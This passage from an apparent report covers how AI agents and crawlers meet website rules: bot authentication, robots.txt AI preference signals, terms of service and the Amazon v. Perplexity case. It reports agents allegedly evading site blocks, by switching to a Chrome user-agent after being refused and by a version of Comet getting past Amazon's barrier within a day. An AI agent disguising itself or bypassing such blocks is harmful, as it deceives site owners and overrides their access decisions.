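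Another worry is that sites will discriminate between agents. A shop with its own assistant has a motive to refuse a rival's, and once a server knows an agent's name, it can show that agent a different page or a higher price. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way to make it harder to single out an agent. A bot registers with an organization, called an anchor, that checks something about it, such as whether a registered company runs it. The bot can then prove to a site that the anchor has approved it without revealing which of the anchor's bots it is. The site can still limit how many requests each bot makes.

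In exchange, owners give up block lists and audits of particular bots. They also cannot match a visitor to a name in robots.txt, so an owner who disallows Claude-User could not apply that rule to an anonymous visitor. The proposal is at an early stage and has had little security analysis, but the IETF working group is taking it seriously. The agenda for the group's July meeting gave it 40 minutes, the same as the signature protocol (IETF, 2026).

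Researchers and journalists sometimes need to visit a website unannounced. A reporter who wants to know whether a shop quotes higher prices to AI agents has to make at least one visit that looks to the shop like an ordinary customer's. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues did this without a false identity. In some of their tests, an AI assistant worked in a person's own browser, which sent its normal User-Agent string, while that person was present and approved each step.

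### Silence and falsehood

An AI agent that runs in the user's own Chrome on a Mac and sends Chrome's user-agent string doesn't disclose that an AI is involved, but the string is accurate. A data-center program that sends the same string when it is neither Chrome nor running on a Mac gives the site false information. Software from another company that identifies itself as GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, also gives the site false information, and it harms OpenAI's reputation.

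Sending Chrome's user-agent string may be a harmless default, but if a site refuses an agent under its real name and the agent then switches to Chrome's string, the only plausible purpose is to make the owner think it is a different visitor. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of doing this. Privacy is a poor defense, since the vendor was willing to identify itself until the site refused it.

An agent that ticks a box labeled "I am not a robot" gives the site a false answer, whatever its User-Agent string was. This is true even if the user is considered the real visitor, because the owner plainly put the box there to find out whether software is operating the page. The agent should therefore stop and let the user decide what to do.

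It also matters whether the user or the vendor decides not to identify the agent. A user who would rather not tell shops which assistant they use is protecting their own privacy, and can weigh that against the risk that a shop closes their account. A vendor that hides its agent by default makes this decision for all its users, many of whom will never hear of it, and benefits because sites block its product less often. Perplexity's Comet raises this problem, and its missing agent identifier became central to Amazon's lawsuit against the company.

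Privacy is a weak reason for a user-triggered fetcher to omit its vendor's name, because the request comes from the vendor's server and the name reveals almost nothing about the person who asked. Meunier and Major similarly say that keys should represent a company or a role, never an individual. The question is harder for browser agents, because the site may already know the user from a login or a home IP address. A sensible default would be for the vendor to declare the agent and give users a setting that removes the name, with a warning that some sites forbid undeclared agents. The setting should never substitute a false name.

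### Who decides which agents are acceptable

A vendor willing to identify its agents may still object to the company that checks them. Hogg and Hwang (2025) argue in *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* that because Cloudflare serves roughly 20% of all websites, its settings become policy for much of the web. They were writing before signed agents existed, about Cloudflare's one-click blocking of AI crawlers, which they feared would shut out newcomers, archives and academic researchers while the big AI companies paid for access.

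Signed agents drew the same complaint. Ingram, in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, quotes the programmer Jordi Montes, who called the scheme an allowlist for the open web and asked for "protocols, not gatekeepers". Ingram discloses that Montes had built a payment service for AI agents, and so had a commercial interest in their moving freely. Ingram thinks Cloudflare's motives are mostly good, but recalls that it once cut off Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for vicious trolling, and that its chief executive called the decision dangerous. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepts request signatures as the right foundation but objects to Cloudflare's version, which Nemethi thinks makes Cloudflare the arbiter and suits companies' bots better than users' agents.

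Nobody needs Cloudflare's permission to use the protocol. Any developer can publish a key on their own domain, and any server can check it without a prior arrangement. Cloudflare has also proposed registries, which are lists of the addresses where agents' keys can be found. Anyone could write one, and site owners would choose which to trust. On anonymous credentials, Cloudflare says that "no single gatekeeper should control participation".

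This answers the objection to the protocol but only partly answers the objection to Cloudflare's influence, because many owners will never compare registries and will keep whatever their provider sets. Chowdhury reports that for domains added from September 15, 2026, Cloudflare by default blocks crawlers in its Agent category on pages with advertising. Owners can opt out, but until they do, a valid signature identifies an agent without getting it access to those pages.

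Anonymous credentials would not remove the problem, because somebody has to run the anchors. Rescorla and Barnes note that the system will be easiest for bots to use if there are only a few anchors, and that a large network company might run its own.

Meunier and Major state that a missing signature is no evidence about the sender, and that their protocol gives a site no grounds to treat an unsigned request differently. The big networks can still do so, and if enough of them do, developers of small or homemade agents will in practice need a large company's approval to reach much of the web.

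## Reading a site's preferences on AI training, search and agent use

The owner of a lens shop might want Google to list its pages and be willing to let an assistant quote prices to customers, but not want anyone to train a model on its reviews. All three uses begin with software fetching the same pages, and the Allow and Disallow lines in robots.txt cover only the fetching, not how the content is used. Gary Illyes of Google, one of Koster's co-authors on RFC 9309, repeated this point in October 2026. Southern (2026), in *Google's Illyes*, reported on a Google video explaining that the standard covers crawling and not what happens to the content afterwards.

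The difference matters because a Disallow line can do too little or too much. An AI company may already have the shop's reviews from a dataset such as Common Crawl's, in which case disallowing the company's own crawler doesn't keep them out of training. If one crawler collects pages for both search and training, an owner who disallows it also loses the search listing.

### Using crawler names to stand for purposes

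Most owners who want to separate these uses do so through the names of crawlers. An owner can, for example, refuse OpenAI's training crawler and admit its search crawler:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

This works only if the vendor runs separate crawlers and describes them truthfully. The owner also has to learn the name of every new crawler and add a group for it. Some effects of blocking a crawler are hard to foresee. For example, Fox points out that a site that blocks Googlebot also drops out of Brave's search engine, which Claude uses to search the web.

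Google took the idea a step further with Google-Extended, a name that no crawler uses when it requests pages. Googlebot fetches the page as usual, and Google then checks whether the site has a group for Google-Extended before using the page in certain AI products. In December 2023 the digital rights group EFF published sample lines for an owner who wants to keep a personal journal out of Google's models:

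```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /blog
```

According to PPC Land, the rule covers the training of future Gemini models and "grounding" in Gemini Apps and Google's Vertex AI service. Grounding means giving a model text from a search index while it composes an answer. The rule does not affect whether or where a site appears in Google Search.

AI Overviews and AI Mode, the generated answers inside Google Search, have a separate control in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. By June 2026, Google was testing this control and the UK's competition regulator had made such a control a binding requirement. PPC Land also reports that it does not affect training. The lens shop's owner needs both controls to refuse Gemini training and stay out of AI Overviews. No combination of the two would let the owner refuse training and still have the Gemini app cite the shop's reviews.

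### Labels for purposes

A more direct approach is to name the purpose itself. Cloudflare introduced Content Signals in September 2025, and an owner can add them to an ordinary robots.txt group:

```
User-Agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

The owner in this example lets every crawler fetch every page but objects to training. *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals* (Tremante and Romm, 2025) proposed definitions for three labels to the IETF. The label "search" covers building an index and providing search results, but not AI-generated summaries. "ai-input" covers giving content to a model for grounding or other "real-time taking of content for generative AI search answers", and "ai-train" covers training and fine-tuning. An owner who leaves out a label, as this one did with ai-input, states no preference about that use. The proposal expired in April 2026 without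 the IETF adopting it, but Cloudflare can add the lines to its customers' files without a standard.

The IETF has its own effort. It chartered a working group called AI Preferences, or AIPREF, in January 2025, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). The group is writing one document that defines the categories of use and another on how to attach them to content. Illyes and Thomson (2025), in *AI Preference Attachment*, proposed a new line for robots.txt, which a server could also send as a header with each page:

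```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

By October, a draft of the IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025) let site owners put a path before a preference, so they could set different preferences for their blog and their shop.

The latest version of the categories is from September 2026. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define three:

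- **AI training** (train-ai) is using content to modify the learned parameters of a generative model. Training a model that only classifies or ranks things does not count.
- **AI use** (ai-use) is using content as input to a generative model, "where the asset is not directly provided by the user".
- **Search** (search) is using content in an application whose main purpose is to select items and send people to them. The results must link to the original, and summaries do not count. A search engine may train models on the content if it uses them only for search.

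The definition of AI use matters most for assistants. A preference against AI use applies if an agent finds a lens review by itself, but not if a person copies the review into a chatbot, because the person has then provided it directly. In the most common case, which falls between these two, the person pastes a link and the assistant fetches the page. Keller and Thomson list it as an open issue whether that counts as providing the content directly. Perplexity started the same dispute when it compared fetching a page to copying and pasting it, and the working group has not settled it.

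The group has revised the categories several times. The IETF's July 2025 version had five: automated processing in general, AI training, generative AI training, AI use and search. The September 2025 version on the IETF's list no longer included AI use. By August 2026 Keller and Thomson had reduced the vocabulary to training and search, and a month later they restored AI use.

Neither of the 2026 versions gives reasons for these changes, but *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) describes discussions that probably explain much of the change. Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, reports that participants mostly agree on what training means and, after heated argument, on what search means. They are still arguing over a third category, which has at various times covered "AI use", "inference" and "grounding". All three definitions remain provisional, and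 the September text carries a note that there is not yet consensus on the section defining them.

#### Conflicts and misspellings

A photograph's embedded data may state a preference that contradicts the site's robots.txt. Keller and Thomson propose that the most restrictive statement should apply unless the parties have some other way to resolve the conflict. A use is disallowed if any statement disallows it, and allowed if none disallows it and at least one allows it. Otherwise the preference is unknown, and they take no position on what a company should do then. A contract that permits the use would normally override all of these statements.

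This is the reverse of the rule for ordinary robots.txt lines, where Allow should win a tie. The reversal seems sensible because a tie between two paths in one file is probably one author's mistake, whereas a photographer and a website may really disagree. The photographer's refusal would mean little if the website could override it.

If a label is repeated within a single statement, however, the last value counts, so an owner who writes "train-ai=n, train-ai=y" has allowed training. A capital letter in a label makes the whole statement unreadable and leaves every preference unknown.

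The two vocabularies look alike but are not interchangeable. Cloudflare's uses "ai-train" and "no" where the IETF's uses "train-ai" and "n". If an owner copies "search=yes, ai-train=no" into a Content-Usage line, software that follows the IETF draft will ignore the unfamiliar label "ai-train" and treat the value "yes" as no preference. The line will therefore express no preference, and no error will warn the owner.

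Few people have had the chance to make this mistake. Lumar, which makes website auditing tools, reported in *AIPREF Content-Usage* on August 22, 2026 that the draft defining the Content-Usage line had lapsed and that only demonstrations by the draft's authors used the line.

### The shared training opt-out of October 2026

Labels like these have a practical problem, which is that existing parsers skip them. On October 30, 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a draft to the IETF that avoids this. As Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, explains, the draft adds no new grammar to robots.txt. The owner writes an ordinary group but puts a purpose on the User-Agent line where a crawler's name would normally go. The draft's example, which Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces, is for a site that wants to keep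 everything except its press materials out of training:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

Participating companies look up a page in this group just as a crawler looks up a path in its own group, and the longest matching rule decides:

- For /reviews/50mm.html, only "Disallow: /" matches. The owner prefers that nobody train on the page.
- For /press-kit/photos.html, both rules match. The Allow path has 11 characters and the Disallow path has one, so the owner is in favor of training on this page.
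- For /press-kit, without the final slash, only "Disallow: /" matches, because the page's path does not begin with the whole of "/press-kit/". An owner whose server uses both addresses for the same page would have stated opposite preferences about it.

None of these answers affects whether a crawler may fetch a page. If the file contains only this group, GPTBot may still request all three pages, and OpenAI would then have to leave the reviews out of its training data. An owner who also wants to save bandwidth has to keep the Disallow lines for individual crawlers or block those crawlers at the server.

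According to Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, a wildcard group never applies to the new token, which is an exception to the usual fallback on "\*". There is a good case for this exception. Owners wrote their wildcard groups to direct crawlers, often years before anyone trained a language model. If those groups counted, an old "Allow: /" would become consent to training, and an old line keeping crawlers off a slow search page would become an objection to it. The drawback is that every owner has to act. Kelley notes that when the draft appeared, no existing robots.txt file stated a preference in this form, not even those that disallowed a dozen AI crawlers by name.

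#### What the companies have promised

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced on the same day that they would honor the signal. Kelley told the working group's mailing list that Anthropic had started to implement it. As of early December, the first start date is two months away, and the same line will have different effects at each company.

| Company | What the line will cover | Start |
|---|---|---|
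| Google | Training and, unless the site has its own Google-Extended rules, grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI | Early 2027 |
| Microsoft | Training only, with a separate preference for grounding | February 1, 2027 |
| OpenAI | Training only, alongside existing rules for its crawlers | "In the coming months" |
| Anthropic | Training | No date given |

Google will interpret a training opt-out more broadly than its wording, treating Google-Extended as disallowed too, which removes the site's content from the Gemini app's grounded answers. The owner can add an explicit Allow for Google-Extended, but Google-Extended also covers Gemini training, so the Allow would presumably permit the training the owner objected to.

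**Microsoft** lets site owners refuse AI training, grounding or both and remain eligible for Bing's search results, according to its announcement quoted in Schwartz (2026), *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*. The grounding preference applies page by page, and Microsoft assumes permission unless the owner objects. Sasson describes a third setting, DisallowExtended, which lets Microsoft's own products such as Copilot ground answers in a page but keeps the page out of the grounding service that Microsoft sells to other businesses. Owners can also set a training preference on a single page, which overrides robots.txt there even if it is more permissive. Keller and Thomson's default rule would give the opposite result.

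Site owners who opted out at Microsoft with NoArchive or NoCache tags will need to set new preferences, because Microsoft will stop treating these tags as AI preferences on March 1, 2027. The tags originally told search engines not to offer readers a saved copy of a page. Any page without a new preference by that date will be open to grounding until Microsoft's crawler visits it again. Even before then, once Microsoft detects either of the new preferences anywhere on a site, it will disregard all of the site's old tags. An owner who updates only ten pages could therefore leave a thousand others without a working preference. From December 15, Microsoft will offer a temporary grounding preference to sites that still use the old tags on that day.

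OpenAI's commitment is the least detailed. *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* says that OpenAI's existing crawler controls will continue to apply and that a later post will explain the implementation. Sasson notes that OpenAI has not said which rule takes precedence if a site allows GPTBot but opts out under the shared name. This would most naturally mean that GPTBot may fetch the page and OpenAI may not train on it, but it is safer for an owner to keep the two rules consistent.

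#### How much the agreement is worth

Kelley's draft has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone can submit a draft and people submit more than a thousand a year. Cooper thinks this may not matter, since the four largest search and AI providers could make the format a standard simply by using it. Site owners would then benefit from having one rule to maintain instead of a growing list of crawler names.

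Cooper's main criticism is that the draft covers only training. The working group has a nearly settled definition of search, and the two companies that run almost all web search signed up to the new signal. They could have given owners an equally simple way to allow search and refuse training, but did not. The industry has also shifted its attention from training to how models use pages when answering people. For a publisher that loses readers to AI answers, a training opt-out addresses the smaller part of the problem. As Fox points out, it also doesn't remove what a model has already learned.

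The opt-out is voluntary, and Abu-Fadel (2026) stresses in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that publishers will depend on companies honoring it. Companies outside the agreement have not promised to honor it. In the working group's vocabulary, Keller and Thomson also leave each recipient to decide whether to follow a preference.

### Logging in, buying and posting

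All of these vocabularies treat a website as a collection of content. None of their labels covers what an agent does to the site when it buys a lens, logs in to an account or posts a review. The table shows which preferences an owner can express with each vocabulary.

| Signal | Training | AI answers | Search listing | Acting on the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate crawler names | Yes, if the vendor separates them | Yes, if the vendor separates them | Yes | Only by disallowing paths |
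| Google-Extended | Yes | Gemini Apps and Vertex AI, under the same switch | No | No |
| Content Signals | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| IETF draft, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shared training token | Yes | Only at Google, as a side effect | No | No |
| Microsoft's page preferences | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Disallowing a path in robots.txt is a rough way to state a preference on agent use. A shop that writes "Disallow: /checkout/" has asked crawlers to stay out of its checkout, but its reason may be that those pages are useless in a search index. Many agents acting for users do not read the file anyway. A shop may also let customers order without leaving the product page, so there is no separate path to disallow.

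The IETF's AI-use category comes closest to covering agents that act on a site, because an agent has to read a page before it can click anything on it. If a shop's owner writes "ai-use=n" and an agent finds the shop by itself, the agent's reading of the product page falls within the category. But the owner has then also refused assistants that only quote a price. Nor can an owner use the category to welcome agents that place orders while refusing ones that summarize reviews. Cloudflare's ai-input label is narrower, since its definition refers to "generative AI search answers", which are unlikely to include purchases.

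Because of this gap, eBay and Shopify wrote their rules for buying agents in prose, even though parsers skip it. A prose rule can allow software to fill a cart but require it to let a person review the order.

Several people have proposed files specifically for this purpose, some under the name **agents.txt**. The proposals usually describe a text file next to robots.txt that lists the actions open to agents, or the location of an interface built for software. People have used the name for different formats, so an agent that finds such a file cannot assume it knows the syntax.

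**Permission manifests** are a more developed version. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, by Marro and colleagues, proposes a file called agent-permissions.json that lists the interactions a site allows and can point to an official interface. The lens shop could use it to let agents search and fill a cart but not pay. Marro and colleagues hope that owners who can state such limits will stop blocking all agents and concentrate on those that break the rules.

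Both ideas are still proposals, and the October 2026 pledges don't help them because those cover training and AI answers. They will also be harder to get adopted than the training token was. Four companies account for a large part of the crawling that worries publishers, and each could decide centrally to leave a page out of its training data. Browser agents come from many developers, some of them working alone, and each would have to make its software read the file and limit what it does in the middle of a task. Site owners have little reason to write a manifest that agents don't read, and while few sites publish one, developers have little reason to support it. A large shopping platform could probably change this by publishing manifests for all its merchants at once.

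### How many sites restrict AI

The best-known early measurement, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024), examined the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains that feed common training datasets. These datasets include C4, a cleaned-up selection from Common Crawl. Between 2023 and 2024, robots.txt restrictions came to cover at least 5% of all the text in C4 and at least 28% of the text from its most actively maintained and important sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

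Later counts show a similar gap to the one between 5% and 28%, with rules for AI crawlers much more common on the largest websites than across the wider web. Large sites have lawyers, valuable archives and staff who edit robots.txt. Many smaller sites never edit the file, and Cloudflare reported in mid-2025 that even among the 10,000 most popular domains, only about 37% had one.

Most such counts look at crawler names, which only loosely indicate how site owners want their content used. Counting the preferences themselves is harder because owners can state them in so many ways. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, lists at least ten independent mechanisms for refusing the training of generative models, including site-wide files, headers and data embedded in images, and says that the signals do not always agree. In March 2026,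 IPTC recommended thirteen techniques to publishers. A publisher that used them all would have thirteen statements to keep consistent, and some publishers also point to licensing terms from robots.txt.

A missing AI preference is difficult to interpret, because some owners have never thought about AI and others deliberately chose not to opt out. EFF, for example, explained how to write the opt-out lines but declined to use them itself, because it wants its material to spread widely and appear in models' answers. A file without those lines looks the same in both cases, which is a good reason for the IETF draft to call such preferences "unknown" and not "allowed".

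### Preferences that a hosting company sets

Many statements in these files come from someone other than the site's owner. Cloudflare offers a managed robots.txt, which it writes and updates for customers who turn it on. When it introduced Content Signals, it added "search=yes, ai-train=no" to the managed files of all the domains using them, more than 3.8 million. For customers on its free plan who had no robots.txt, Cloudflare published text explaining the signals but set no preference.

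The owners of the 3.8 million domains had chosen a feature meant to discourage AI training, so "ai-train=no" is a fair statement of what they wanted. It is less clear that they had a view on "search=yes". Many people who get one of these lines will never read it, and an AI company cannot find out who did. Keller and Thomson write that a preference in robots.txt implies only that a server is its source, and that the preference might be the owner's, somebody else's or a mixture of several.

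Defaults can also go against an owner's wishes. Fox advises people whose sites are missing from AI answers to check whether a host, a delivery network or their own legal department has set up a block without telling them. Even a setting the owner picked can do more than intended. In Cloudflare's menu, choosing "Block" for AI training also stops Googlebot, Bingbot and Apple's crawler from crawling the site for search. An owner who wants to refuse training but stay in search has to choose "Disallow AI Training".

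An AI company should still honor a host's default against training, because the site owner chose the host and can change the setting. If companies could ignore any line that a host might have written, they could ignore nearly all of them, including defaults that owners kept because they agreed with them.

A default is weaker evidence of what a particular owner thinks, which matters when an agent has to judge how strongly somebody would object. Shopify's line about unreviewed purchases is in the files of merchants who never asked for it, and Shopify has its own interests in the line because it runs the checkout. Some of those merchants would gladly accept an agent's order that no person had reviewed. An agent that finds the line in a lens shop's file knows what Shopify wants but can only guess what the shop wants, although asking the user to review the order before paying would satisfy both.

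## Terms of service, "no AI agents" notices and what the law adds

Website owners can use their terms of service to set limits that robots.txt syntax cannot express, and a court may enforce those terms. Enforcement depends on the clause, on who agreed to it and, since August 2026, partly on whose computer contacted the site.

### What the clauses forbid

Many large sites wrote their rules on automation with scrapers in mind. The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent* quotes Amazon's Conditions of Use as prohibiting "data mining, robots, or similar extraction tools". That wording fits a program that copies prices much better than one that buys a lens for a customer. eBay addressed this gap by naming buy-for-me agents and LLM-driven bots in its user agreement.

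Since August 2023, the New York Times's terms of service have barred anyone from using its articles without permission for "training a machine learning or artificial intelligence (AI) system". That clause does not cover an assistant that summarizes one article for a reader, because it isn't training a model, but other clauses in the same terms may.

Site owners can also show a notice during a visit. In September 2026, Amazon began showing a popup to people who had sent Muse, Meta's AI assistant, to shop there. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, quotes it: "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Unlike a clause in a long agreement, which is addressed to everyone and which most people never read, the popup is aimed at a particular kind of visitor, and anyone who sees it knows what Amazon wants.

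### When terms bind a visitor

US courts treat a site's terms like any other contract, so they look for some form of agreement. With **clickwrap**, the visitor ticks a box or presses a button beside a statement that they accept the terms, and courts usually enforce those terms. With **browsewrap**, the page links to terms that say using the site counts as acceptance. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, refused to hold a customer to browsewrap terms. The link was at the bottom of every page, but the customer had never clicked it and had no particular reason to.

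Courts are more likely to hold a visitor to a site's terms if the visitor actually knows them. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio's software queried a database of domain-name owners every day, and each answer came with Register.com's terms. Verio argued that it saw the terms only after it already had the data. The appeals court in New York rejected this argument, comparing Verio to someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand, notices the price on the way out, and comes back for another apple every day. Not knowing the price might excuse taking the first apple, but not the later ones. Similarly, an AI vendor that has received a letter from a site's lawyers about its terms cannot plausibly claim not to know them.

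Even terms that somebody has accepted may not cover every visit. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California found that Facebook's and Instagram's terms governed people's use of their accounts but did not prohibit Bright Data, a scraping company, from collecting public pages while logged out.

An AI agent cannot be a party to a contract, but it can probably commit its user to one. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract for the person using it even if no human reviewed what the software did. If an agent opens an account for its user and ticks "I agree", the user has very likely agreed to the terms, so the agent should ask the user first.

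| Situation | Whom the terms probably bind |
|---|---|
| The user has an account and accepted the terms | The user |
| The agent accepts the terms while opening an account | The user |
| The agent reads a public page with a link to the terms in the footer | Nobody, unless the user or vendor knows the terms |
| The vendor keeps visiting after a letter that explains the terms | Possibly the vendor |

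The vendor decides how the agent behaves on thousands of sites but often has no contract with any of them, while the user, who has the contract, has little control over the agent's design. This probably helps explain why Amazon first sued Perplexity under anti-hacking laws, which don't require a contract.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The dispute is older than Comet, Perplexity's browser. According to The Decoder, Amazon asked Perplexity in November 2024 to stop using shopping agents in its store. In a later letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, which made returns hard for customers. Amazon wrote that Perplexity had agreed to halt its agents until the two companies settled on terms.

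Perplexity released Comet in 2025, and by early August Amazon had noticed its agent in the store. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on August 19 to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and that Perplexity released a version that got past it within 24 hours. The parties dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the agent's User-Agent string after Amazon blocked it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and sued in November. Perplexity responded publicly that large corporations were using legal threats "to block innovation and make life worse for people" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

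#### How the Assistant shops

Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, described how Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, finds a product. For a user who wants a lens, it works roughly like this:

1. The user tells the Assistant what to look for. Comet, running on the user's computer, loads a page from Amazon as any browser would.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
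3. Those servers work out what to do and send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The Assistant follows the instructions in the browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

Perplexity chose not to send a User-Agent string identifying the Assistant, so nothing in the browser's requests shows that an AI is navigating. Smith put that choice at the core of the dispute because the string would have allowed Amazon to block the agent.

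#### The March injunction

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. The CFAA is primarily a criminal law, but companies can sue under it. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond its authorization, obtained information that way, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

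On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which applies until the case is decided. She had called it a close question at the hearing, but in her written order she found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Amazon met the $5,000 requirement by counting the hours its staff had spent on tools to detect and block Comet. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) concludes more broadly that if a website prohibits AI agents from entering accounts, continued access may be illegal even when the user has given the agent permission.

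eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that Chesney barred Perplexity from using agents to reach Amazon's protected systems and told it to destroy the data it had obtained that way. She delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit then put it on hold until the appeal was over.

#### The ruling of August 4

A three-judge panel threw out the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the judges read that word to mean a person or a company. Smith wrote, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person". The remaining question was whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to access Amazon's computers.

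The judges decided that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's servers. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that access means entering a computer system or part of one. In the panel's view, the user entered Amazon's servers with the Assistant's help, while Perplexity only received screenshots from the user's machine and sent instructions back to it.

Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a saved address at checkout. Amazon reasonably replied that Safari mostly displays pages, while the Assistant acts autonomously on directions from Perplexity's servers, so its actions should count as Perplexity's. Smith accepted that the Assistant does more than collect data passively and that no earlier case was a perfect match.

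The panel settled the doubt partly with the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favor. Smith also pointed out that if Perplexity's access were a crime, customers who switched on the Assistant might be guilty of aiding it. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress meant to expose those customers to prosecution. This seems the best part of the ruling, because a shop's objection to an agent is a poor reason to make criminals of its customers, whoever is judged to operate the agent.

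California's law defines access more broadly, to include causing a computer to process data. The judges still rejected Amazon's claim under it for the same reason, that the user caused the access.

They also found little evidence that Amazon would suffer serious harm before trial. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option. Smith considered this rather abstract, and doubted how far customers would blame the Assistant for a poorer experience they had chosen. Only one security risk in the Amazon expert's declaration involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

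#### What the court did not decide

Smith wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The judges ruled only on the meaning of access, on these facts and at this stage of the case. They left open whether, on a different record, Perplexity might control its agent closely enough to count as the one entering Amazon's servers, as well as other kinds of claim, including torts (civil wrongs such as trespass). ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that the court never decided whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had proved enough loss.

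The fifth footnote may matter most to site owners. Smith wrote there that Amazon remained free to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". Amazon had lost its attempt to use hacking law, but it could still hold its customers to the terms they had agreed to.

In August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case continued before the trial court.

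### Why Facebook won against Power Ventures

Ten years earlier the same appeals court had ruled for a website in a case that looks similar. Power Ventures ran a site where people could see their contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotion that rewarded users for inviting friends, Power triggered messages to those friends within Facebook. Its users had consented, but Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter. Power carried on, and the court held it liable under the CFAA for what it did after the letter.

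The court gave the example of a person whose friend lends them the key to a safe-deposit box so they can borrow some jewelry. If the person arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun, the bank can throw them out and forbid them to return, even though the friend gave permission. The person needs permission from both the friend and the bank to get to the box.

That reasoning would have favored Amazon, since Perplexity also had users' consent and a letter telling it to stop. Smith wrote that the cases differ in several respects but mainly developed one, that the earlier court had assumed Power "accessed" Facebook and focused on authorization. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* draws a sharper factual contrast, saying that Power's own systems directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook, while everything Perplexity did passed through the user's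 computer.

In these states, the legal risk now depends a good deal on where the software runs, which Educated Guesswork considered a poor guide to whether an agent is a crawler or a browser. A cloud browser that logs in to a customer's account from the vendor's data center looks more like Power than Comet, even if it does the same shopping. Cooley therefore warns developers that agents will carry greater risk if they don't use the customer's computer as a relay.

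In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit found that scraping public profiles was probably not access "without authorization" under the CFAA. A vendor's server that fetches a public lens review therefore faces little risk under that law in the states the court covers. hiQ still lost, because the trial court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

### The friends of the court

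Several outside groups filed friend-of-the-court briefs in the Amazon appeal because they expected the result to affect more than shopping. EFF, Mozilla and three other organizations supported Perplexity. Smith quoted at length their account of how Comet communicates with Amazon and said it described the system most clearly. On the facts, the brief by McSherry and colleagues visibly influenced the outcome.

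The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University also backed Perplexity. According to the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, they warned that Amazon's interpretation would discourage public-interest journalism and research. Reporters and academics use automated tools to study how platforms treat people, and platforms have reason to refuse them. If a platform's refusal alone could make a visit a federal crime, platforms would have a say in who may investigate them.

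Trade groups for retailers, publishers and airlines took Amazon's side, including the News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents news publishers. All of these industries have reasons to care who comes between them and their customers. Publishers lose visits when software answers readers' questions for them, and airlines have fought ticket resellers in court for years. In 2021, Southwest won a preliminary injunction against Kiwi.com, which was selling its tickets, because the court found that Kiwi had probably broken the airline's terms.

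In a statement that Constantin quotes, Amazon argued similarly that apps which buy things for customers should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". It compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which work with restaurants, and to online travel agencies, which work with airlines. The comparison is only partly convincing. A delivery app lists restaurants on its site and builds a business on their menus, whereas Comet operates the customer's Amazon account, much as a personal shopper would. But shops may turn away personal shoppers, and Amazon can reasonably want to know when an agent is using its site.

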